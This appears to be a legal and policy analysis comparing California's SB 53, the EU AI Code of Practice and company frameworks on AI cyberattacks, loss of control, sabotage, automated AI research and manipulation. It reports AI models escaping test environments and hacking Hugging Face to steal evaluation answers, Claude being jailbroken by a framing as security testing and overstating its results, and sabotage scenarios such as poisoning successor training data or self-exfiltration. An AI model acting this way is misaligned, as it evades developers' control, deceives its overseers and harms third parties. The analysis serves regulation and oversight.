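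This arrangement depends on the government's willingness to work with Anthropic. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. If the order ended the NNSA's testing, Anthropic would still have to assess nuclear risk under the Code, but without the agency it had relied on to measure that risk.

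## Cyberattacks

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert advice to a human attacker therefore doesn't count, although the act does count such advice when it concerns a chemical weapon. The Code doesn't require the model to act without human oversight, so its cyber offence category covers models that help human attackers as well as models that attack alone.

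California's bill also covered help with cyberattacks until the Legislature narrowed it before passage. The act's findings, reproduced by AGORA, still name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General could cite that phrase and the instruction to construe the act liberally in arguing for a broad reading of the oversight condition. A court would hesitate, however, to restore through interpretation coverage that the Legislature had removed.

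There is a reasonable case for treating hacking differently from weapons. Security staff look for the same flaws as criminals so they can repair them, whereas very few people have a legitimate need for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic describes finding vulnerabilities as a high-risk "dual-use" activity and lets security professionals apply to use its models for it. The drawback is that California's condition leaves out the kind of misuse that companies have reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in 2025 that multiple companies had found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks.

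### Whose oversight counts

The act does not specify who must oversee the model. On a literal reading, a criminal who watches the model closely is a human supervising it, so the attack falls outside the definition. The Attorney General could reply that oversight is "meaningful" only if its purpose is to prevent harm. The word "oversight" does suggest a check on bad conduct, but "intervention" and "supervision" also describe what a criminal does when directing an attack. The Attorney General's reading would also bring back most of the assisted attacks that the Legislature removed. The literal reading seems better to me, even though it puts a developer in a better legal position when criminals supervise its model more closely.

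Any one of the three kinds of involvement, if meaningful, takes an attack outside the definition. Someone who ignores the model for a week but steps in at the decisive moment has probably intervened meaningfully.

California's definition most naturally includes cyberattacks that a criminal orders but does not supervise. If a criminal gives an AI agent a target and doesn't check on the agent until the damage is done, the criminal is to blame, but nobody oversaw the model's conduct.

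### What the companies' thresholds measure

Companies often use threat modelling to set their cyber thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as identifying how various threat actors might use a model to cause harm, then mapping the possible pathways. Because the method starts with threat actors, it tends to produce thresholds about whether a model helps them, which fit the Code better than SB 53.

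The table includes the tiers in OpenAI's compliance framework, the one cyber level in Google's framework, and an example tier that METR wrote for its template in August 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it measures | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Match public resources, or give material technical help to active operations that use known methods | Help to people | The Code, if the help is significant |
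| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Remove bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Both | The Code, and partly SB 53 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Autonomy | SB 53, though the Code also applies |
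| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Help to people | The Code |
| METR, example tier | Carry out damaging attacks alone, at no more than the cost of human experts | Autonomy | SB 53, though the Code also applies |

Help and autonomy are hard to separate in OpenAI's Tier 2. A small criminal group gains most from a model that can do the group's work for it, so the model's autonomy is the help. Tier 3 is closer to California's wording because its second criterion involves a person who supplies only "a high-level desired goal", roughly like a criminal who gives the model an order and leaves.

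OpenAI's category descriptions match California's list less closely than OpenAI's tiers do. Under loss of control, OpenAI lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model, but not cyberattacks. An unsupervised cyberattack therefore has to go under cyber offence, which OpenAI defines, in the Code's language, as "enabling" attacks. Only Tier 3 makes clear that cyber offence includes attacks by a model acting alone.

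Google describes its cyber domain as the risk of models "assisting" in an attack, but in practice this mostly covers California's case of a model attacking on its own. A model that can attack a company unaided would also be extremely useful to a criminal, who would only have to start it, so it should reach an uplift threshold too. However, a model can reach that threshold because it is a very good assistant and still fail when left alone. Google's cyber threshold can miss a model that attacks someone without being asked to. Google addresses part of that risk in its separate misalignment domain.

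METR's example tier is the only one in the table that includes a number. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR pairs the tier with strong protection against theft of the model and identity checks on customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. Two companies using this test could compare their results, which they can't do with Google's "severe scale" or OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets". But a test challenge normally has a known solution and nobody defending the system, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could carry out an attack on a real bank.

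Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence, but its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic uses the EU Code's name for the category and doesn't limit it to models acting without human oversight, so it covers both models that help people carry out attacks and models that attack on their own. The category therefore matches the Code's and includes California's narrower one, which is limited to attacks without meaningful human oversight.

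The company also takes this broad view in its proposals for new laws. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that governments require testing for four risks, one of which is "offensive cyber operations", with no mention of human oversight. It also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. A legislature that adopted both recommendations would require developers to test whether their models could help human attackers, but its definition of catastrophic risk would exclude such help.

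### Cyber results in system cards

SB 53 allows a developer to publish its required risk summaries inside a system card. The developer can then use the same cyber results to meet both a voluntary policy and a legal duty, and it isn't always clear which one it is addressing.

Two system cards from February 2026 show the difference a cyber threshold makes. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of about 100% on Cybench, a set of security-competition challenges, when the model had 30 attempts at each. The model also scored 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated its cyber tests, but its voluntary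 policy had no cyber threshold, so no score could have triggered safeguards under it.

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. Google can therefore report in a model card that a model has passed the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level.

Tests such as Cybench have the model work alone, so they measure autonomy even when the company's threshold concerns how much the model helps people. The tests match California's definition more closely than the thresholds do. To measure how much a model helps a criminal, a company would have to compare people working with and without it, which is slower and more expensive.

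Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although the thresholds in its voluntary policy did not require this. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to launch partners for defensive work, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A reader who looked only at the thresholds would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's caution about cyberattacks.

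### The same $2 billion loss under both laws

Suppose a cyberattack carried out with an AI model costs a shipping company $2 billion, of which $1.3 billion is destroyed equipment and data and $700 million is sales lost while its systems are down. In one version, a criminal group chooses the target, reads the model's results every day and decides what the model should do next. In the other, somebody gives the model a broad goal and nobody checks on it until the damage is done.

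| Question | Criminal group directs the model | Agent acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss pass California's $1 billion threshold? | Yes, with $1.3 billion in property | Yes, with $1.3 billion in property |
| Is the conduct on California's list? | No, because people supervise it | Yes |
| Is a foreseeable and material risk of this attack a catastrophic risk? | No | Yes |
| Does the Code's cyber offence category cover it? | Yes, if the attack is large-scale and sophisticated | Yes, on the same condition |

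The Code requires signatories to assess cyber offence for every model, so the risk is in scope regardless of the $2 billion figure. The figure matters later, when signatories estimate how severe an attack could be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the agent attacked the company against everyone's wishes, signatories would also have to consider loss of control.

In the EU, both versions of the attack could be serious incidents that the signatory must report. In California, the developer must report the unsupervised attack as a critical safety incident, but would normally have no duty to report the one the criminals directed, even though the shipping company lost the same amount.

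The directed attack still matters for the developer's next risk assessment, even though California's definition doesn't cover it. If the criminals made only a few easy decisions, it becomes foreseeable that the same model could carry out the whole attack without them. The definition does cover that risk, so the developer would have to consider it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic described a real campaign close to this boundary, which it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, and decided what data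 to take.

Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". California's test is instead whether the intervention was meaningful. Five short decisions may be a small share of the work and still be meaningful if they determine who gets attacked and what the attackers steal.

The 80 to 90% figure is therefore less useful to a court than it looks, because it measures how much work the people avoided, while the act's definition depends on what they still controlled. For the same reason, the label "autonomous" cyberattacks, which METR and Americans for Responsible Innovation both use for California's category, can mislead. This campaign was highly autonomous by most standards, but it probably falls outside the definition.

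The Attorney General's best argument would be to treat parts of the campaign separately. The act refers to "conduct" that is a cyberattack, not to a whole campaign. Claude worked through many steps between approvals that nobody watched, and one such stretch might itself be a cyberattack. This argument is stronger if the people approved each stage without understanding it, which is hardly meaningful oversight, and weaker if they checked the results carefully. They had reason to check, because Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

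The group also got around Claude's safeguards by presenting its work as legitimate security testing. The group, not Claude, evaded the developer's control, because Claude did what its users asked. The Attorney General might still argue that Claude evaded that control, which California's definition covers even when humans oversee the model.

Another difficulty is that the act does not define "cyberattack". If the word covers only attacks that damage or disrupt a system, spying might not qualify. EU sanctions law defines the term more broadly, to include unauthorised access to information systems and the interception of data. The European Systemic Risk Board uses that definition in its work on AI, but a California court would not have to follow it.

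Almost none of these questions arise under the Code, because a model that lets a small team attack thirty organisations has significantly increased what the team can achieve, whether or not the team was supervising the model.

Even if the campaign had met the oversight condition, it probably would not have met California's definition of catastrophic risk, because Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or losses near the thresholds.

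### Which losses count

Cyberattacks rarely kill or injure people, so the $1 billion threshold for property damage matters more here than for weapons. However, much of the cost of a cyberattack is not property damage.

| Loss | Does it count towards California's $1 billion? |
|---|---|
| Equipment or data that the attack destroys | Yes |
| Stolen money and ransom payments | Almost certainly |
| Restoring damaged systems | Probably, as a measure of the damage |
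| Secrets that the attacker copies and the owner keeps | Unclear |
| Sales lost while systems are down | Probably not |
| A fall in the victim's share price | No |

Lost sales, which insurers call business interruption, are the most important doubtful case. The act does not mention them. The Attorney General could argue that a company's contracts and goodwill are intangible property and that the attack damaged them. But a sale that never happened is not obviously the company's property. If only $600 million of the shipping company's losses were property and the other $1.4 billion were lost sales, the unsupervised attack would probably fall below the threshold, even though the total loss was still $2 billion.

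Copied secrets are also hard to count as lost property, because a company whose designs are stolen still has them. Their value may collapse once a competitor has them too, and a court could call that damage to intangible property. It would then have to separate the fall in the designs' value from any fall in the value of the company's shares, which the act excludes. How courts treat this loss could decide whether large-scale industrial espionage ever reaches $1 billion in damage.

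Cyber losses also tend to be spread across many victims. If an agent releases one malicious program that costs 10,000 companies $150,000 each, the total is $1.5 billion, and the single release gives the Attorney General a good argument that it was one incident. If the agent instead attacks the same companies one at a time over six months and causes the same losses, a developer could call each attack a separate incident.

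OpenAI's compliance framework refers to "$1 billion of property damages or losses", which could be read to include non-property losses. This reading would be safer for OpenAI to use internally, because OpenAI wouldn't have to predict how a court would classify each loss. Under the Code, a signatory can count every row in the table when estimating severity.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

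*Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, a warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board on 25 June 2026, centres on losses other than loss of property. The board wrote that frontier models can already carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". That public statement would make it hard for a developer of a leading model to argue that an unsupervised attack was unforeseeable under SB 53. The developer could still dispute whether the risk was material, because the board gives no probability or estimate of losses.

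The board is most worried about how little time defenders will have. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, but models can now do it in minutes or hours. Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Because banks share much of their software and depend on the same suppliers, many could be hit at once, and the disruption could cause a general loss of confidence in the financial system.

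California's definition fits badly when many separate groups exploit the same flaw in the same week. It requires the harm to come from a single incident, and these attacks would probably count as many. Frozen payments and lost confidence are also not property losses, however expensive they are. The EU's definition can include both the separate attacks and these harms, because it requires neither a single incident nor lost property.

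The warning also bears on Google's framework, which recommends securing models at its cyber level against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recognises that well-resourced states might also want such models, but considers stronger protection probably unwarranted, partly because automated defences could adapt if somebody stole the model. Two months later the board predicted that attackers would probably gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. It also thought malicious groups would likely obtain such models eventually, including by theft. Google may be right about the long run, but a stolen model would do its damage in the short to medium term, when the board expects attackers to have the advantage.

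Some of the harm the board describes would not need an attacker. If models find serious flaws faster than banks can test the repairs, banks may have to choose between leaving a flaw open and installing an untested repair that could bring down their systems. An outage caused by a rushed repair is not a cyberattack, so it is not on California's list. It also does not fit the Code's description of cyber offence, so a signatory would have to look for it in the open search.

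## Loss of control, crimes committed by AI, and AI that speeds up AI research

An AI agent that hacks a company without being asked has carried out a cyberattack and has also escaped its operators' control. SB 53 and the Code both cover this loss of control. But laws and company frameworks often group it with crimes that a model commits, a model's tendency to work against its developer, and its ability to speed up AI research.

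An investigator can establish whether a model evaded control or committed a crime, because both are conduct. Misalignment is a tendency and may never show in a model's behavior. Automating AI research is an ability that companies want their models to have.

| | Evading control | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Misalignment or sabotage | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
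| SB 53 | Listed conduct | Listed conduct | Not named | Not named |
| The Code | Loss of control | Not named | Possible cause of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | Loss of control | Loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Google | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Not named | Combined with AI research | Two critical levels |
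| Anthropic | "Loss of control" in its compliance framework | Not mentioned in its announcement of that framework | "AI sabotage" in its compliance framework; a threshold in its voluntary policy | A threshold in its voluntary policy |

### The conduct that California lists

SB 53 lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" without defining evasion or control. Unlike cyberattacks and the four crimes, evasion counts even when people are supervising the model.

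The word "evading" suggests more than a mistake. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong database, its owner can still stop it. An agent that ignores an order to stop and moves its work to another machine has clearly evaded control, but one that finishes its current task before obeying is harder to classify.

The clause on crimes covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording avoids the problem that nobody can prosecute a model, but it leaves unclear how to treat intent. If a software fault makes a payment agent send $2 billion to the wrong people, a developer could argue that this isn't theft, because a person who did the same by honest mistake would not be a thief. If the agent invents invoices to meet a revenue target, the conduct looks like theft whether or not machines can have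 intentions. California's Attorney General might look for evidence of a plan in the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

The list of crimes is also short and omits arson. Suppose a factory owner tells an agent to start a fire using furnaces it is authorised to control, and the fire destroys $1.5 billion of property without hurting anyone. The agent has obeyed its user, so it has not evaded the user's control, and using authorised access is probably not a cyberattack. The loss is above California's threshold, but the conduct probably doesn't meet the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

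The Code has no equivalent clause on crimes. If a criminal orders an agent to extort money and then leaves it unsupervised, the agent is still doing what the criminal wanted, so this is not loss of control in the ordinary sense. A signatory would have to consider the risk under cyber offence if the agent hacks its victims, and otherwise look for it in the open search.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's compliance framework classifies both evasion and California's four crimes as loss of control. An agent that steals on its user's orders therefore falls in the same category as an agent that nobody can stop.

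OpenAI's tiers measure two abilities together.

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to deceive or avoid monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow tests when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
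| 3 | Better than the leading experts at most complex projects, over long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

For cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, a model can reach Tier 3 by meeting either of two criteria. The loss-of-control tiers have no alternative criteria, so a model apparently needs both abilities. An agent that could run a huge fraud by itself but could not hide its reasoning would not clearly reach Tier 2. The $3 billion bank fraud described earlier fitted none of the Tracked Categories in OpenAI's voluntary policy. It now belongs to a named category, but no tier measures a model's ability to commit it.

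OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the tier descriptions mentions self-improvement or the speed of AI research. OpenAI's detailed thresholds for self-improvement are in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Readers of the compliance framework therefore can't tell which part of the tier system is more settled than the rest.

### Google's combined domain

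Until April 2026, Google treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain. It then combined misalignment with machine-learning research and development in version 3.1 of its framework, on the grounds that both could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks.

The combined domain has a Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. A model reaches the level when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

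At that level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It is sensible to consider a model's tendencies once its abilities have triggered an assessment, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during testing. The evidence about tendencies would then be least reliable for the models Google most needs to assess.

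Misalignment has no Critical Capability Level of its own, since both of the domain's critical levels concern AI research. A model that was poor at AI research but good at evading the operators of a power grid could therefore reach only the tracked level, which Google associates with "significant" rather than "severe" harm.

### Sabotage in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic names "AI sabotage and loss of control" as a risk in the announcement of its compliance framework. Its voluntary policy has a threshold that Anthropic called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.1 and "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4. In both versions, the threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It applies if these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage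 that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Unlike OpenAI's tiers, this threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. The same model could be below the threshold while it answers questions in a laboratory and above it once it is allowed to write most of the company's security code.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes how the sabotage might happen. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, poison the data used to train its successors, or copy itself outside the company. Anthropic also included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. It prioritized versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

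SB 53 is hard to apply to this kind of sabotage because the sabotage may hurt nobody when it happens. Suppose a model alters the results of a safety test, and its developer releases a flawed successor as a result. Two years later, the successor evades its operators' control at a chemical plant and 90 people die. California's definition covers harm to which the development or use of "a frontier model" contributes, in an incident involving "a frontier model", but it doesn't require these to be the same model. The Attorney General could therefore argue that using the first model materially contributed to the 90 deaths. The developer's best reply would be that nobody could have foreseen such a long chain of events.

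### How companies measure AI research

The companies' thresholds for AI research differ in how much faster the work must become and in what counts as evidence.

| Threshold | What must happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (voluntary policy) | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (voluntary policy) | The model produces a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
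| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress, probably because of automation |

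OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps individual researchers. That help is easier to observe than the pace of the whole field, but it may not speed up progress. Researchers who write code twice as quickly may still spend weeks waiting for an experiment to finish. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold.

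In April 2026, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would cut a company's yearly gain to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold, which equals the company's record from before AI helped. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain would take two years at threefold a year. The April wording could have counted this, but the July wording does not, because the company has not exceeded its earlier record.

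Anthropic explained that a steady rate gives little reason to expect further acceleration, and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. That aim is reasonable, but the April version would have covered a danger that the July version does not. A company in this position depends on AI for much of its research, so a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with the work, even if progress stays steady.

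Google recommends unusually strong protection against theft for models at its research thresholds. On the research organisation RAND's scale of security levels, it recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with a strengthened level 2 for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Google reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use a research model to build other dangerous models.

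### Why neither law has a category for AI research

Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives automated AI research its own risk category, because SB 53 defines risk by incidents and the Code treats such research as a source of risk. Anthropic similarly writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that automated research could "further amplify" other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and Google calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor".

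Automated research can still be part of an assessment under either law. In California, a developer that uses one model to build another more quickly should consider whether this contributes to a foreseeable and material risk that the second model will, for example, help someone make a weapon. SB 53 allows for this because its two references to "a frontier model" can be to different models. However, it does not tell developers to look for this connection, and a company could easily miss it by assessing each model separately.

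The Code gives more direction. Its general list of dangerous capabilities includes automating AI research, and that list applies to every systemic risk, not only loss of control. A signatory should therefore also ask whether faster research would lead sooner to a model that helps with biological weapons.

The label "loss of control" doesn't cover every risk from automated research, however. In its February report, Anthropic warned that automated research could disrupt the balance of power within and between countries even if people remained fully in control of it. A government could use it to gain five years of weapons research in one year without losing control. The Code partly covers this risk by including concentration of power as an example in its open search, but a signatory may conclude that the risk is not systemic. SB 53 covers the risk only if it leads to one of the listed kinds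 of conduct. Some proposals, including Anthropic's, would name automated research separately.

### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", partly because its best model was far from fully automating the work. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

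Six months later, in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

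METR's estimate supports Anthropic's conclusion but does not show that Anthropic has already observed the doubling its policy describes. The policy concerns capabilities in general, and models may be improving more slowly on work that is hard to specify or grade. METR and Anthropic may also be comparing different periods. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

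A company in the same position might not have crossed the other companies' thresholds. A doubling falls well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold increase in speed. It would probably count as "substantially accelerating" under Google's first level, but only once it had happened, because Google's wording doesn't cover expected acceleration. Anthropic's threshold does, which suits the problem better because a company may already be training its next model by the time it confirms a doubling.

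Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic plans measures at this threshold that include ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not. It promises to delay development until it can make such an argument, but only in limited circumstances, mainly if it has clear evidence that every competitor either will not soon have a comparable model or has strong safety measures.

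Crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger any duty under SB 53, because the Legislature dropped the July 2025 bill's requirement to report such crossings. The act does require a yearly framework review, but if the pace of progress has doubled, each review now covers as much change as used to happen in two years.

The faster pace affects signatories' forecasts under the Code of when they will exceed the highest capability tier they have reached. If Anthropic had expected to reach the next cyber tier in twelve months at the old rate, it should now expect to take about six.

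### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had left a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models did this to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

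The OpenAI case clearly involves conduct on California's list. The models went where their developer had tried to stop them from going, which is evasion, and they attacked another company's systems without anyone directing them to. Copying the answers might also count as theft. Conduct during testing is included because SB 53's definition covers a model's development as well as its release.

Neither incident was a catastrophe under the act, because evasion without large harm does not meet the definition and the published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or losses near California's thresholds. But the definition concerns risk, so the incidents affect what the companies must assess next. OpenAI can no longer treat evasion as a remote possibility. The remaining question is whether a similar escape could foreseeably reach a hospital network or a bank and do enough damage to meet the thresholds.

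California's rules on reporting incidents use different tests.

| Ground for reporting under SB 53 | Harm required | Does the OpenAI incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | More than 50 people or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model | A death or bodily injury | No |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | A death or bodily injury | No |
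| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None | Arguable |

The deception ground excludes evaluations designed to produce such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that breaking through a technical barrier is not deception. The Attorney General could reply that a model which presents stolen answers as its own work deceives its developer about its abilities, and that an evaluation is a form of monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI much, because a test of whether a model can solve a problem is not designed to find out whether it will steal the solution. That would change if OpenAI had been testing for such theft. As for increased risk, an agent's ability to leave a test environment and enter another company's systems is fairly strong evidence that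 it could carry out a more harmful attack.

The incident that Hugging Face's co-founder called "mind-blowing" may therefore have been reportable in California only if the models' cheating counts as deception. That seems a poor test for whether the state should be told. A rule covering any unintended escape into an outside system would be easier to apply.

The Code's reporting rules are simpler here. METR's comparison of the laws lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate kind of incident, with a five-day reporting deadline and no minimum number of victims. A signatory could still dispute whether a particular breach was "serious".

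The companies' own thresholds also fit these events imperfectly. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control emphasise the ability to avoid detection, so a model that escapes but is easy to detect might not reach Tier 2. Google's rules require it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before "further development", so it could run a routine test of an unfinished model before making that judgement.

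### The European inquiry

By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. It also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model.

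Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

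On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company violated the AI Act, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

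The size of the harm matters less in the EU than in California, because signatories must assess loss of control and cyber offence for every model in scope. The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic assessed those risks properly, even though the breaches were small. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

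The companies' strongest defence is probably that the Act does not cover such research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers raised this objection in October because both incidents happened during testing.

The exclusion applies only before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a company testing a model it already sold in the EU. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean much less if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, and that an unreleased model does not meet it yet. The Commission would then have to argue that once a company releases a model, the duty also covers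 its earlier development. That argument would leave out any model the company never released.

Timing could also matter, because both companies disclosed the incidents before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. If the Commission based a case on whether their containment and risk assessments were still inadequate after that date, it would avoid an argument over fines for earlier conduct.

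## Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified risks with no counterpart among the conduct that SB 53 lists. Signatories must assess it for every model in scope, but a developer subject only to the California act can ignore it unless the manipulation leads to something the act lists, such as theft. Companies disagree more about how to test for manipulation than for weapons or cyberattacks, and one company doubts that testing before release is the right approach.

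### What the Code means by manipulation

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes the risk as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The appendix's example is a model that significantly enhances these three abilities, particularly over many turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. According to the appendix, such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people's protected characteristics.

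The Code doesn't define "strategic" or "distortion", although these words do most of the work of separating manipulation from things that resemble it.

Ordinary persuasion can change beliefs without distorting them, as when a health ministry uses a model to write honest, clearly labelled messages about vaccination and a million people change their minds. The boundary is less clear when a campaign uses only true facts but selects them to mislead. The Code lists persuasion as one of three means, and it emphasises hidden influence but doesn't require it. I think the most sensible reading is that influence becomes distortion when it bypasses people's judgement, whether or not each statement is true.

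Misinformation, unlike harmful manipulation, can be unintentional, as when a model mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date. The Code covers such errors elsewhere, listing a tendency to produce misinformation among the sources of risk and "false" content among the examples for the open search. A model's unintended political slant would also be hard to call strategic, although it could shift more opinions than a deliberate campaign if hundreds of millions of people use the model. Anthropic tests for slant separately, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that argue opposite sides of an issue, and rated Claude Mythos 5.1 even-handed on 98.3% of them.

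Most fraud falls outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation because it targets individuals, but a scheme that deceives a million savers targets a large population. Under the clause on decision-makers, a single victim can also be enough. For example, the definition covers a case in which someone uses a model to befriend a central banker under a false name and, over three months, steers one decision on interest rates. Emotional harm to individual users is a separate problem, unless someone exploits it to influence people on a large scale.

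### How OpenAI rewrote the definition

OpenAI's compliance framework copies the Code's descriptions of CBRN and cyber offence almost word for word. For manipulation, OpenAI wrote its own.

| Element | The Code | OpenAI | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Risks from "enabling" distortion | Risks "stemming from" distortion | Little; OpenAI's wording is slightly looser |
| What the manipulator distorts | Behaviour or beliefs | Behaviour | Drops beliefs, though an example mentions public opinion |
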